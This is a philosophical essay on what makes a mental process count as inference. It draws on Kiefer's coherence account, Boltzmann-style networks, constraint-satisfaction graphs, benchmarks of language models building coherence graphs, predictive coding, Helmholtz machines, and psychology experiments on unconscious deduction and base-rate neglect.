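The network accepts both explanations together only 4% of the time with the correct weight, but 72% of the time with the sign reversed. Both versions follow the same settling rule and settle equally well, and the combination the second settles into most often has a much lower energy than any the first can reach.

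Low energy therefore means coherence as measured by the network's own weights. If the weights misrepresent how rain and lorries are related, the network will settle into a view that is highly coherent according to a false theory of the council. People can do the same, and Harman's account is not meant to guarantee true conclusions. But because energy depends on each network's own weights, nobody can compare the coherence of two networks by comparing their energies.

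### What settling leaves to learning

Kiefer says the network's coherence can be shown to increase as it updates its units, but this is a tendency and doesn't hold at every step. For example, the network with the correct weight is at its lowest energy when the lorry unit is on and the rain unit is off. Updating the rain unit will still switch it on 9% of the time, which raises the energy by 2.29.

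These uphill steps are useful because a network that only went downhill could get stuck. Suppose the rain unit's net input were 0.2 instead of −0.29. With rain on and lorries off, the energy would be −0.2. Changing either unit alone would raise the energy, but changing both would lower it to −0.4.

Designers control randomness by dividing every net input by a number called the temperature. In simulated annealing, they start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, so the network explores widely at first and then spends most of its time in the best combinations it has found. At a temperature of 0.25, the network with the correct weight spends 79% of its time in its lowest-energy state, up from 44%.

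A cold network is better at finding the single most coherent view, which is closer to what Harman wanted, but its units are no longer on as often as Bayes's rule requires. At this lower temperature, the rain unit on its own gives 24% on a wet morning, instead of the correct 43% it gave before.

Settling changes the units' states but not the weights, so it can't correct a false constraint. Learning, a separate and slower process, corrects the weights. The trainer compares the network's behaviour when data fix some of its units with its behaviour when it runs freely, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. If two units are on together more often in the free run than in the data, the weight between them goes down. Training on records that show lorries on 4% of wet mornings would gradually move the false weight of +2 back towards −2.

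A trained network of this kind is a generative model, meaning that it can produce examples like those it has learned from. With neither unit fixed, the two-unit network for rain and wet streets produces rain with wet streets 18% of the time, rain with dry streets 2%, wet streets without rain 24%, and neither 56%, exactly as in the town. Fixing the wet-streets unit and letting the other settle runs the model backwards, from effect to cause. This seems to deserve to be called inference more than a stored "43%" would, since the same weights give probabilities in both directions and also when there is no evidence.

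### Coherence as a graph of constraints

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1998) treats coherence as a quantity to maximise over any set of elements, such as propositions, concepts or goals, whether or not a neural network represents them. Elements that cohere have a positive constraint between them, and elements that conflict have a negative one. Accepting both elements or rejecting both satisfies a positive constraint, while a negative constraint requires accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight that reflects its importance, and the task is to accept some elements and reject the rest so that the satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight.

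This last clause counts rejecting both of two conflicting propositions as a violation, even when both are false. For example, "today is Tuesday" and "today is Wednesday" conflict, so there is a negative constraint between them, but on a Friday we should reject both. In Hinton and Sejnowski's network, a negative weight adds no energy when both units are off. Adjusting the biases can make the two formulas agree, but someone writing constraints by hand could easily overlook the need to do this.

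In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, Huntsman (2025) represents the task as a graph, with a node for each proposition and an edge for each constraint. Each edge has a weight between −1 and 1, negative for conflict and positive for support. Dividing the nodes into two groups cuts the edges that run between them, and the division's coherence is minus the sum of the cut edges' weights. The most coherent division therefore separates propositions that conflict and keeps together those that support each other.

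"It rained in the night" and "the street is wet" support each other (+1), and each conflicts with "the street is dry" (−1). Separating the third proposition from the other two separates both conflicting pairs and scores 2, while every other division scores 0. But the score doesn't determine which side to accept, because accepting only the dry street is exactly as coherent, by this measure, as accepting the rain and the wet street. Huntsman breaks such ties by giving priority to data, so if we look out and see a dry street, we accept that side. If no proposition has this priority, a person has to review the result and choose.

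A graph of pairs can also miss a contradiction. Suppose it contains "it is raining", "the street is dry" and the rule "if it rains, the street gets wet", and we judge pairs only by whether both could be true. The three can't all be true, but any two of them can, so every line in the graph is positive and the most coherent division accepts all three. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, recognise that the classical theory has no natural way to relate three or more propositions at once, and sketch an extension with constraints on larger groups. A neural network can avoid this problem with an extra unit for "the street is wet", provided its weights make the rule and the rain together switch that unit on.

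Finding the best division also takes a lot of computation. A computer can check the roughly four million divisions of 23 propositions, but each extra proposition doubles the number, and people hold far more than 23 beliefs. No known efficient method is always exact. In *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, Wright finds conceptual confusions in the claim that humans make explanatory inferences by computing such a function. The amount of computation required is by itself a reason for caution about that claim. If brains only approximate the best division, then explaining what people conclude requires identifying which approximation they use, since different approximations can lead to different conclusions.

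Settling is one such approximation. According to Huntsman and Thomas, researchers in this tradition have usually computed coherence with a neural network, and recent work has adapted this method using the physics of magnets, where the energy has the same form as in Hinton and Sejnowski's model. Settling copes well with an occasional bad constraint because, as Hinton points out, other constraints can usually combine to override any single one. In the lorry example, there were no other constraints to override the false weight.

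### Asking language models for the constraints

Researchers have nearly always drawn coherence graphs by hand, which makes it easy to build the desired conclusion into the weights. Huntsman and Thomas tested whether large language models could produce the graphs. They randomly generated 76 graphs with between 5 and 23 propositions, and wrote an algorithm to turn each graph into simple statements that agree and conflict as the graph specifies. One set might include "the living room is hot" and "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold". They gave a model the statements in a single prompt, in a more formal notation, and asked it to list which related pairs were consistent and which weren't.

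On a scale where 1 is a perfect copy of the original graph, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 0.90 on sparse graphs, where few pairs are related, and 0.69 on dense ones. The open model QwQ-32B scored 0.92 and 0.62, while the small model phi-4 scored about 0.4 on both. Attaching degrees of uncertainty to the statements made little difference. In a revised version of the paper, *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference*, Huntsman and Thomas (2025) report that o1-mini and its successors o3-mini and o4-mini copied sparse graphs perfectly half the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are probably a poor guide to what current models can do.

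The test measures how well a language model judges pairs of statements. In the proposed system, a separate program then searches for the division of the statements that maximises coherence. Huntsman and Thomas separate the two tasks because they regard language models as suited to quick judgments and explicit search as suited to slow ones. So even a perfect score wouldn't show that a language model raises the coherence of its own internal states. Huntsman and Thomas also looked for signs of the constraints inside some models, using simple measures of how strongly the models link one word to another, but the results were inconclusive.

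The models also judged something weaker than the mutual support that BonJour and Lewis had in mind. The prompt defines consistent statements as ones that can hold without contradiction, and limits links to statements about the same thing. "The living room is hot" and "the living room is bright" therefore get a positive line, though neither makes the other more likely. The search then treats accepting that the room is bright while denying that it is hot as a small loss of coherence. A system for real arguments would need a standard closer to mutual support.

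Huntsman and Thomas also compare ChatGPT 4's ratings with a graph that Thagard drew by hand in 1992. The graph concerns the captain of an American warship who had to decide in 1988 whether an aircraft on his radar was an attacking fighter or an airliner. Huntsman and Thomas examine the four pairs of statements whose ratings differ most, side with ChatGPT each time, and call its performance superhuman. That claim is much too strong, because they are the only judges, they examine only four pairs, and Huntsman says that for two of these Thagard knew the statements were consistent but coded them otherwise for technical reasons. The comparison does show how much a hand-drawn graph can depend on its author's modelling choices.

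### Predictive coding

Hinton and Sejnowski's units represent things as true or false, but much of perception concerns quantities such as distance. Predictive coding, which Kiefer discusses in Karl Friston's 2005 version, represents these quantities in a hierarchy of layers. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and sends that prediction down. Dedicated error units compute the difference between the prediction and the lower layer's actual activity, and send only this difference up. The layers adjust their estimates until together they have made the errors as small as they can.

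Each error is weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance, so a reliable signal counts for more than a noisy one. Suppose that someone expects a cup to be 100 cm away, with a variance of 16, and her eyes indicate 110 cm, with a variance of 4. Her estimate starts at 100 cm, and the sensory error of 10 pulls it upwards. As it rises, a growing error relative to the expectation pulls it back. The estimate settles at 108 cm, where the sensory error is 2 and the error relative to the expectation is 8, because multiplying these by their precisions of 1/4 and 1/16 gives 0.5 in each case. Bayes's rule also gives 108 cm if the uncertainties are bell-shaped. In fog, with a sensory variance of 16, the estimate would settle halfway, at 105 cm.

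An estimate of 108 cm can arguably count as a conclusion that could be true or false. Kiefer argues that spreading probability over distances amounts to giving a probability to each of many hypotheses, such as "the cup is between 107 and 109 cm away". This seems reasonable, but it doesn't settle the harder question of whether the states represent the distance at all, which also arose for on-off units.

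Harman did not say how to weigh coherence against conservatism. Kiefer suggests that precision sets this balance, since it determines how far new evidence can move an existing estimate. Hinton and Sejnowski's network lacks this conservatism, because its starting states make no difference once it has settled. Past estimates affect the result only through the biases and weights.

The exchange rate can be wrong, like any other part of the model. If the system treats a foggy view as a clear one, it will settle at 108 cm as smoothly as before.

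### Answering in a single pass

Settling takes time, and calculating the probabilities exactly would take longer. *Varieties of Helmholtz Machines* notes that a network with h hidden units (units whose values the data don't fix) has 2^h possible hidden states. The Helmholtz machine, which Hinton, Dayan, Frey and Neal proposed in 1995, avoids searching through these states by learning to guess them from the data.

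The Helmholtz machine has separate generative weights, which run downwards from causes to data, and recognition weights, which run upwards from data to causes. In training, each set provides targets for the other. When the machine processes real data, the generative weights learn to reproduce the data from the causes that the recognition weights assign to it. When the machine generates its own data, the recognition weights learn to recover the causes that produced it. After training, perception takes a single upward pass, with no settling.

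A single pass is faster than settling, but its results are less coherent. Units in the same layer have no connections with each other, so in the lorry example the rain unit and the lorry unit come on independently given the wet streets. In the settled network with the correct weight, rain is on 27% of the time, lorries 48%, and both together 4%. Even a perfectly trained single pass, which gets the 27% and the 48% right, will have both on 13% of the time (0.27 × 0.48), so the incoherent combination occurs about three times as often as it should.

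Kiefer accepts that the Helmholtz machine arguably doesn't carry out coherence-maximising inference in Harman's sense, because it doesn't use its expectations while it is perceiving. Its inventors acknowledged that this lack of downward influence made it less plausible as a model of the brain. Kiefer points out, however, that training still makes the machine's sets of representations more coherent.

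Machine-learning researchers call this kind of shortcut amortised inference. The system does the hard computation during training and reuses the results for all its later answers. This raises a difficulty for an account that uses both of Kiefer's marks, because a single pass may be only the product of inference rather than inference itself.

The machine can respond sensibly to inputs that were not in its training data, so it does more than recall stored answers, as a person might recall that 17 × 23 is 391 after working it out once. It also needs far fewer numbers than a lookup table would. A unit with 30 on-off inputs has 30 weights and a bias, whereas a table of every possible input would have about a billion lines. Within the range of its training, the pass also preserves truth fairly well.

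The Helmholtz machine does less well when the prior changes. Suppose the rainy season begins and rain now falls every other night, so that wet streets should mean a 75% chance of rain. In the settling network, raising the rain unit's bias from −3.33 to −1.95 is enough. In the Helmholtz machine, the corresponding change is to the generative weights, and the recognition weights still give 43% until further training updates them. The machine can do this training on mornings it generates itself, so it needs no new data. A designer could add an input for the season, and the recognition pass would then adjust at once, but only to the kinds of change covered in training.

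A single pass seems to preserve truth without itself raising coherence, and so to show only one of the two marks. Kiefer could still count the pass as inference because training made it coherent, but that would be too generous. An engineer could calculate the right weights on paper and install them in a machine that had never learned anything, in which case the engineer would have made them coherent.

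If the machine makes its single-pass guess and then updates the rain unit once, with the link to the lorry unit in place, both units are on together 4% of the time instead of 13%. In this small case, one step of settling makes the combination exactly as coherent as it should be. A larger network would need more steps, but a brain that guessed quickly and then corrected itself could keep most of the shortcut's speed and still revise its view in something like Harman's way.

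## Can a process preserve truth without inferring, or infer without preserving truth?

It is doubtful whether the Helmholtz machine's single pass counts as inference, but a table of sums is easier to judge. Suppose someone writes down the sums of all 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 and builds a machine that looks up the answers. Given 47 + 35, the machine returns 82, and if the table has no errors, its answers are always correct.

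### Sums without adding

The table passes even the part of Kiefer's test that concerns merely possible cases. In the wet-streets example, a tester could get an out-of-date answer by putting a glass roof over the high street. No such change can make a sum wrong, because 47 + 35 is 82 in every possible situation. Within its range, the table therefore preserves truth as strictly as a valid deduction does.

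A lookup table with no entry for 100 + 1 can't produce that sum. A child who knows the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying can work it out, along with much longer sums, by adding in columns. A table would need a million entries to cover every pair of numbers up to 999, and 10^24 to cover every pair of numbers of up to 12 digits.

The child also uses a lookup table, though, since she remembers that 7 + 5 is 12 rather than working it out. Unlike the machine, she also has a procedure for combining a few stored facts into answers she has never stored. So finding stored answers inside a mechanism doesn't show that it only looks things up. Failing at 100 doesn't show this either, because a mechanical adder with two dials for each number also stops at 99, even though it carries.

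The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds conversations. Its programmers list every sensible conversation possible within a fixed time. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. The transcript would look like the work of an intelligent person, but Block argued that all the intelligence in it belongs to the programmers.

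Block's machine, like the billion-line table about streets, is too big to build, but a counterexample to a definition only has to be possible. If a process could give perfect answers without inferring, then inference can't consist in giving good answers.

Requiring coherence as well as truth-preservation doesn't obviously exclude the table of sums. Kiefer allows a deduction to be the revision of a very small set of acceptances, and "one number is 47", "the other is 35" and "their sum is 82" are coherent. His best reply is probably that the machine's states, like the gutter's, don't represent anything, but that reply again relies on a theory of representation to exclude the case.

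### A habit that matches the facts

A learned association can also preserve truth. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) imagine someone who eats a banana every morning and thinks about the next day's breakfast every evening. After a while, the thought "I will eat a banana tomorrow" brings up "I will eat something yellow tomorrow". Since bananas are usually yellow, the second thought is nearly always true when the first is.

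Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum deny that this person is inferring. The colour of bananas explains how the link arose, but the link now works regardless of what the thoughts mean. In another of their examples, a strange psychology experiment has linked the thought "Donald Trump is the American president" to "the sun will one day explode", and that link works the same way.

Whether the banana link is a false positive depends on how broadly we describe the process. The link preserves truth, but the general mechanism, which connects whatever occurs together, often doesn't. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum later point out in *Non-Inferential Transitions* that thinking of salt leads to thinking of pepper even if there is no pepper on the table. Kiefer could therefore say that we should judge the mechanism as a whole, and that association fails that test. But he wants to count simple induction as inference,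 and a general habit of expecting whatever has usually happened before produces bad generalisations as well as good ones.

### Preserving truth by form

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum draw the line elsewhere. In the later paper, they take inference to be a subset of the truth-preserving processes in the mind, namely those that preserve truth because of their logical form. The basic case is what they call a bare inferential transition. A step from state A to state B is one if:

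- A and B are discursive, meaning that they are composed of distinct parts, as sentences are
- the mind's architecture contains a rule whose "if" side fits the way A's parts are arranged and whose "then" side fits the way B's parts are arranged
- no other factor intervenes to produce the step

A thinker might go from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow" by the rule that if X is an AN, where A is an adjective and N is a noun, then X is an N. The same rule applies to black dogs and wet streets. An architecture contains the rule if, other things being equal, every thought that fits the "if" side produces one that fits the "then" side. The thinker doesn't have to represent the rule, which avoids the tortoise's regress.

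This definition excludes the table of sums, which needs a separate line for each pair of numbers. It also excludes a system whose designer has built in the step from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". If retraining can't alter that step, it isn't an association, but its rule applies only to rain and streets, whereas modus ponens applies to any subject.

Some truth-preserving steps that look like good inferences also do not meet the definition. "The apple is red" guarantees "the apple is coloured", but the step has no general form, since "X is Y, so X is Z" is not a valid rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a person infers that the apple is coloured only if she also uses the thought "if something is red, it is coloured". Otherwise, the step is an association, and repeated experience of one idea without the other should weaken it. The prediction is clear, but it is hard to see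 how anyone would get much experience of red things without colour.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also exclude transitions between mental images from inference. The mind might combine an image that carries only a colour with one that carries only a shape to produce an image of a red square. Although this resembles going from "it is red" and "it is square" to "it is red and square", they argue that the rule has to specify particular features, because an image has no separate part for redness that a general rule could pick out. They use the same idea to explain why people take longer to compare two shapes when they have to rotate one further in imagination. If each rule only turns an image from one angle to the next, a turn of 60 degrees needs many steps.

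If they are right, much of early vision isn't inference, however accurate it is, and neither is the settling of Hinton and Sejnowski's network, since its unit for "it rained in the night" has no parts. Kiefer replies that the internal structure of representations may well explain some inferences, but that inference in general doesn't require it. A rule that ignores subject matter is valuable because a thinker can apply it to topics she has never met before. It is less clear why a process without such a rule can't be a more limited sort of inference.

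Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition also may not need truth-preservation. The rule that took us from "brown cow" to "cow" also takes us from "toy gun" to "gun", even though a toy gun isn't a gun. In the 2017 paper, they leave open whether the mind's logic is respectable, so a mind with a bad formal rule could still infer. Under the later paper's description, using that rule wouldn't count as inferring. The earlier version seems better for psychology because it allows people to have faulty rules of inference, but it makes truth-preservation neither sufficient nor necessary for inference.

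### Evidence, conditioning and symmetry

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer a practical test for distinguishing inference from association. Suppose you learn that bananas are really red and that every yellow one you have seen was part of a prank. You will stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. An association doesn't respond to reasons like this. To weaken it, someone has to present one item without the other many times (extinction) or train a competing response (counterconditioning).

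Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum illustrate the contrast with a student, Marcus, who goes through a degrading initiation to join a fraternity. People in his position tend to like the group more than those who joined without suffering, whereas association predicts that the bad feelings will attach to the fraternity. The usual explanation is that Marcus believes that he isn't stupid and that he would be stupid to endure this for a mediocre group, so he concludes that the group is excellent. Suffering doesn't have this effect on people with a low opinion of themselves, as we would expect if they lack the first premise. This is good evidence against simple association, although the experimenters infer the premises from the change in attitude rather than observing them directly.

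Mandelbaum's other test is whether a link works equally well in both directions, as he expects an association to. But "ulterior" brings "motive" to mind faster than "motive" brings "ulterior". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit this is a problem and suggest several explanations. "Motive" has more links, so its activation may spread more thinly. People also store the whole phrase "ulterior motive", which starts with "ulterior". Or the order in which people learn two words may make one easier to recall.

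These explanations are plausible, but they leave the test with little practical use. A tester who finds an asymmetry can always attribute it to something other than the association. A symmetrical result isn't decisive either, because two propositions can support each other to the same degree.

### A premise that nobody noticed

If the mind's architecture contains a logical rule, people should follow it without trying. Reverberi, Pischedda and colleagues (2012), in *Deduction without awareness*, tested this by hiding one of the premises. Participants read a sentence such as "if there is a 3 then there is an 8" for two and a half seconds. A 3 then appeared for 50 milliseconds between two strings of random characters, so briefly that nobody reported seeing a number. An 8 then appeared, and participants had to say whether it was odd or even. Anyone who had already concluded "there is an 8" should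 have answered faster. Comparison trials looked the same, but the hidden number was irrelevant.

Given the sentence "If there is a 3, then there is an 8", the 41 people in the analysis responded in 601 milliseconds when the hidden number was 3 and the visible one was 8, which is the conclusion of modus ponens. That was about 21 milliseconds faster than in the comparison trials (p = 0.008). When the numbers were swapped, so that concluding "there is a 3" would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent, they were only 10 milliseconds faster, which could easily be chance. They were also no faster when the sentence said "or" instead of "if", or when it ended with "then there is not an 8". An ordinary association between 3 and 8 should have sped up responses in all these cases.

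The evidence that direction matters is weaker than it looks. A gain of 21 milliseconds is reliably different from zero and a gain of 10 isn't, but this doesn't show that the two gains differ. Reverberi and colleagues compared modus ponens directly with the average of the control problems (p = 0.026), for which the gain was only 1 millisecond. One of those controls, in which nothing follows from the premises, had a gain of 12 milliseconds. Reading "if there is a 3 then there is an 8" may also create a temporary one-way link from 3 to 8. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum wouldn't call that link an association, because it isn't symmetrical, but it wouldn't be a general rule either.

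Two other valid patterns produced no reliable gain: disjunctive syllogism (from "A or B" and "not A" to "B") and modus tollens (from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A"). Yet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that Marcus unconsciously reasons by modus tollens. Their claim is compatible with this result, since Marcus has much longer to think and the modus tollens problems contained extra negations. Still, the experiment supports at most one automatic rule of logic.

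Some participants may also have glimpsed the hidden premise. When Reverberi and colleagues told 13 people to look for it, those people could tell whether it was a number or a letter 56% of the time, slightly better than guessing. In a further experiment, the gain from modus ponens appeared even in people who couldn't tell the two apart. But other claims about unconscious rule-following have fared badly. Tal and Mudrik (2024) ran two large experiments on whether people can add numbers while following instructions they can't see, and failed to replicate a positive result from 2012.

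### Validity or the look of it

In another method, people see the whole argument but are asked to ignore its logic. Handley, Newstead and Trippas (2011), in *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction*, asked people to judge either whether a conclusion followed from its premises or whether it was believable. A valid argument might have an absurd conclusion, such as that a feather is heavy. Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, set out to test the account that a quick judgment based on belief pre-empts a slower logical analysis that uses working memory. If that account is right, judging believability should be the easier task.

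In later experiments, Handley and colleagues found the opposite, that judgments of belief took longer than judgments of logic. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, conflict between logic and belief made belief judgments slower and less accurate but hardly affected logical ones. Howarth, Handley and Walsh (2015) had people generate random numbers during the task, and again found that belief judgments were less accurate and more affected by conflict. People apparently respond to an argument's form even when trying to consider only its conclusion.

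But in three experiments, Ghasemi (2022) found that some invalid arguments can interfere with judgments of belief as much as valid ones. The premises of these arguments didn't settle the conclusion, but surface features made it seem to follow. Ghasemi concludes that people do draw intuitive inferences, but that these follow superficial features of structure that happen to coincide with validity.

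A process can also preserve truth on familiar problems, though not because of logic, if it follows a rule that responds equally to valid and merely valid-looking arguments. Following such a rule doesn't show that people are only associating ideas, since they are still responding to the argument's structure. On the 2017 version of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, the process could count as inference by a rather poor mental logic. On their later description it couldn't, because the rule doesn't preserve truth by its form.

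### Induction and the continuum

These experiments concern deduction, but Kiefer's main case against a sharp boundary is simple induction, which follows the same conditional probabilities as association. Suppose a learner has seen 100 rainy days, and the high street was wet on 90 of them. The council then builds the glass roof, and the street stays dry on the next 20 rainy days. If the strength of the association matches the proportion of rainy days on which the street was wet, it falls from 90% to 90 ÷ 120, or 75%. Someone who knows nothing about the roof and keeps count will also lower her estimate to 75%.

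So the test of evidence against conditioning groups association with this kind of induction, and separates both from reasoning that brings in another belief, such as "the high street now has a roof", which lets a person change her mind on the first day. Kiefer accepts that ordinary belief revision clearly differs from retraining a link, but he thinks the changes conditioning produces are rational in the same sense as those simple induction produces.

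Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that reasoning with probabilities may depend on form. Some psychologists propose that people think in a mental language that can attach a probability to a sentence-like thought. Such a language could explain how someone reasons from "rain makes the street wet 90% of the time" to a confident prediction about a particular day. It explains less well how she arrived at 90% from her record of wet and dry days, the step that most resembles association.

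Laukaityte and Colombo argue for a continuum rather than a sharp boundary. It runs from merely causal transitions, which are neither rational nor irrational, to a person's conscious reasoning in language. A transition's position on it depends on things like the kind of system, the stored information it draws on and the task that uses the result.

Paul Bello, commenting on a summary of their chapter, objects that deliberate reasoning is more flexible than the inferences of subsystems and may use more abstract information. He thinks we still need a sharp boundary if these differences are large enough. This doesn't follow, since the two ends of a continuum can differ enormously. He also suggests that species differ in whether they have certain capacities at all. This is a better objection, because a mind either can or can't apply one rule to any subject matter, even if it applies the rule unreliably.

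A single continuum from mere causation to conscious reasoning is probably also too simple. The table of sums is accurate, but experience doesn't change it. The banana link changes with experience but not with argument. A mechanical adder applies one procedure to every pair of numbers in its range but learns nothing. These three have no obvious order on the continuum. It may be more useful to ask separately whether a process extends to new subject matter, uses other beliefs and changes with evidence.

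### Can anyone infer badly?

People also seem to infer in ways that don't preserve truth. Someone who knows that rain wets the streets sees wet streets and concludes that it rained, forgetting that cleaning lorries also wet them. Or she learns that it didn't rain and concludes that the streets are dry. As deductions, these are the fallacies of affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent, and many people find them convincing. If inference has to preserve truth, then either these people aren't inferring or their reasoning preserves truth after all.

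Kiefer suggests that this reasoning is better than it looks. A person who affirms the consequent may be looking for the best explanation of the wet streets, and rain is the only one she thinks of. In the original example, where the lorries wet the streets on 15% of mornings without rain, her conclusion that it rained is right on 60% of wet mornings. A person who denies the antecedent may be asking only how likely wet streets are, given that it didn't rain. Her conclusion that the streets are dry is right on 85% of mornings without rain. Both conclusions are reasonable, but they answer a different question from the one a logician would ask.

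Base-rate neglect is a harder case. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects it in 90% of those who have it but gives a false alarm in 9% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and about 9 of them test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 healthy people. A person with a positive result therefore has about a 9% chance of having the disease. Many people give a far higher figure because they neglect the 1% base rate.

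Kiefer points out that such answers can be optimal if we replace the base rate with one half. The prior odds are then even, the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 9 = 10, and the posterior odds of 10 to 1 give a probability of 91%. In his view, the person has misrepresented the problem and then reasoned correctly. He also suggests that systematic errors can come from shortcuts that work well in one setting and fail in another. Such a shortcut preserves truth in general, though not in the case the experimenter chose.

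The worry is that if we may attribute whichever base rate fits a person's answer, no answer could count as bad reasoning. For any answer strictly between 0% and 100%, some base rate makes it correct. An answer of 50% would be right if about 9% of people had the disease, and an answer of 99% would be right if about 91% did.

We can make Kiefer's reply testable by requiring the same misrepresentation to explain several answers. Suppose we also ask about a worse test, which gives false alarms in 30% of healthy people, and keep everything else the same.

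| How the person answers | False alarms 9% | False alarms 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes's rule with the true base rate of 1% | 9% | 3% |
| Bayes's rule with a base rate of one half | 91% | 75% |
| Repeating the test's hit rate | 90% | 90% |

With the original test, we could hardly tell a person who assumes a base rate of one half from one who repeats the hit rate, but with the worse test we can. To defend the person who answers 90% both times, Kiefer would have to say that she took the base rate to be 47% in one problem and 75% in the other, although we told her it was 1% in both. It is much simpler to say that she reasoned badly. His account therefore allows for bad reasoning, as long as we don't attribute a new misrepresentation to her to explain every answer.

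His reply still handles one case awkwardly. Someone may remember the 1% base rate, repeat it correctly when asked, and answer 91% anyway. She has represented the base rate but hasn't used it. Ignoring a premise one has in mind is a typical example of what people mean by bad reasoning, and it seems artificial to call it a failure to represent the problem.

Some people do use base rates when told to. Thompson et al. (2018) asked 224 people to judge either by a stereotype or by the statistics. When the two conflicted, people with high cognitive capacity did better with the statistics than with the stereotype, even under a strict deadline. If these people neglect base rates in other experiments, it may be because of how they understand the question, which fits Kiefer's account.

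Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum instead treat a misinference as a performance error, which can occur when brain damage or interference from another system prevents a rule from working normally. They say a mind can contain a rule even if systematic errors leave it describing only a small percentage of the steps the mind takes. If so, counting true conclusions could give an observer a very inaccurate picture of the mind's rules. If a dry street makes someone think of rain because she associates the two, they count her mistake as an association, not a bad inference.

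Laukaityte and Colombo can accept unreliable inferences more easily, because they evaluate an inference partly by its speed, the resources it requires and its usefulness to the organism. Imagine a rabbit that concludes "fox" whenever it hears a rustle, although only one rustle in twenty comes from a fox. Running away unnecessarily does little harm, while staying could be fatal. By Laukaityte and Colombo's standard, this may be a good inference even though its conclusion is usually false. Kiefer could reply that the rabbit concludes only that there may be a fox, but he would need evidence for this reading, such as the rabbit running further when foxes are more common.

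### Uncertain premises

A valid deduction can also lead from probable premises to an improbable conclusion. For example, ten independent beliefs can each be probable while their conjunction is improbable. If the beliefs aren't independent, the conjunction can be even less probable.

Suppose each of ten premises has a probability of 0.95. Each is then false in 5% of possible situations. In the worst case, these situations never overlap, so at least one premise is false in 10 × 5% = 50% of them. In general:

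probability that all the premises are true ≥ 1 − (sum of the probabilities that each is false)

The ten premises therefore guarantee a probability of only 0.5 for their conjunction. If the premises are independent, the conjunction's probability is 0.95^10, or about 0.6. If they are all false in exactly the same situations, it is 0.95. With twenty such premises, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. A valid conclusion weaker than the conjunction may be more probable, but the premises don't guarantee that it is.

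A chain of inductive steps has the same weakness. If each of ten steps gives a false output in 5% of the cases where the original input is true, we can be sure only that the whole chain gives a true output in at least half of those cases. BonJour, whom Kiefer cites, requires inference to be truth-preserving "to some degree". Each step in this chain would meet that standard even if the required degree were high, but whether the whole chain meets it depends on the degree we require.

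Counting a system's true conclusions can mislead us about whether it preserves truth. A system that reasons perfectly from ten independent, uncertain premises may produce a false conjunction 40% of the time. Another system may be right 98% of the time because it always predicts that the desert will be dry, whatever the premises. A fair test of truth-preservation should use only cases where all the premises are true, and then change the premises to see whether the conclusion changes when it should.

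### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian's taking condition, which requires a thinker to take her premises to support her conclusion, rules out false positives while still counting errors of reasoning as inferences. The table of sums isn't inferring, because it doesn't take anything to support anything. A person who affirms the consequent is inferring even though her argument is invalid, because she takes the wet streets to support the conclusion that it rained.

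It is hard to say what "taking" is. If it is a further belief that the premises support the conclusion, it looks like the extra premise that never helped Achilles. Boghossian prefers to say that the thinker follows a rule of inference. He thinks rule-following can't be analysed further, and suggests that reasoning may be as hard to fit into a scientific view of the world as consciousness is. If he is right, perhaps no measurement of a neural mechanism could show whether it infers.

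Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that much of taking is less mysterious. When the mind's architecture contains modus ponens, the rule guides the thinker from premises to conclusion, and they regard this as an implicit form of taking. They add a richer form, in which the thinker is also disposed to form the thought "P, therefore Q". Their example is a logician who has decided that modus ponens is invalid. Her mind still moves from premises to conclusion automatically, but she wouldn't endorse the step. She makes a bare inferential transition, whereas someone who accepts modus ponens makes a rich one.

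This distinction is useful, and neither form requires consciousness. But the implicit form has the same problems as their formal rules. A system whose representations have no parts can't use it, and on the stricter version of their account it excludes people whose rules are invalid. The explicit form would include those people if their rules were formal, but it requires the concept "therefore", which a rabbit presumably lacks.

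### When a conclusion depends on its premises

Siegel argues in *Inference without Reckoning* that people often infer without being able to say what they are responding to. For example, you might be queuing at a post office, listening to the clerk explain prices to the customer ahead, when the clerk strikes you as kind. Without knowing it, you are responding to her friendly manner, her expressions, her tone of voice and the way she handles the parcels. You couldn't list these features or state a general principle connecting them with kindness.

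Boghossian requires a reasoner to be aware, or able to become aware, of why she moves from some beliefs to others. In the kindness case, you can't become aware of why you judged the clerk to be kind. You might know that you noticed her manner but not that it led to your judgment, or you might not know that you noticed it at all. Siegel thinks that in either case it would be implausible to deny that you inferred her kindness.

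For Siegel, the hallmark of inference is epistemic dependence, meaning that a conclusion's justification depends on the premises and on how well they support it. If timidity makes you underestimate how far you can jump, your conclusion that you must walk around the puddle is badly founded because the estimate is badly founded. The judgment about the clerk can also be badly founded, since she may handle parcels carefully only out of habit. This mark needs no special explanation to cover poor reasoning, because a conclusion drawn from bad grounds still depends on them.

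The accounts disagree about the kindness case. Kiefer could call your judgment an inference if the cues are a good enough guide to kindness. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum probably wouldn't call it one if you went straight from image-like perceptions to the word "kind" by a rule about particular faces and voices. The case seems to favour Siegel, because we criticise people who judge others on poor evidence, even when they can't say what the evidence was.

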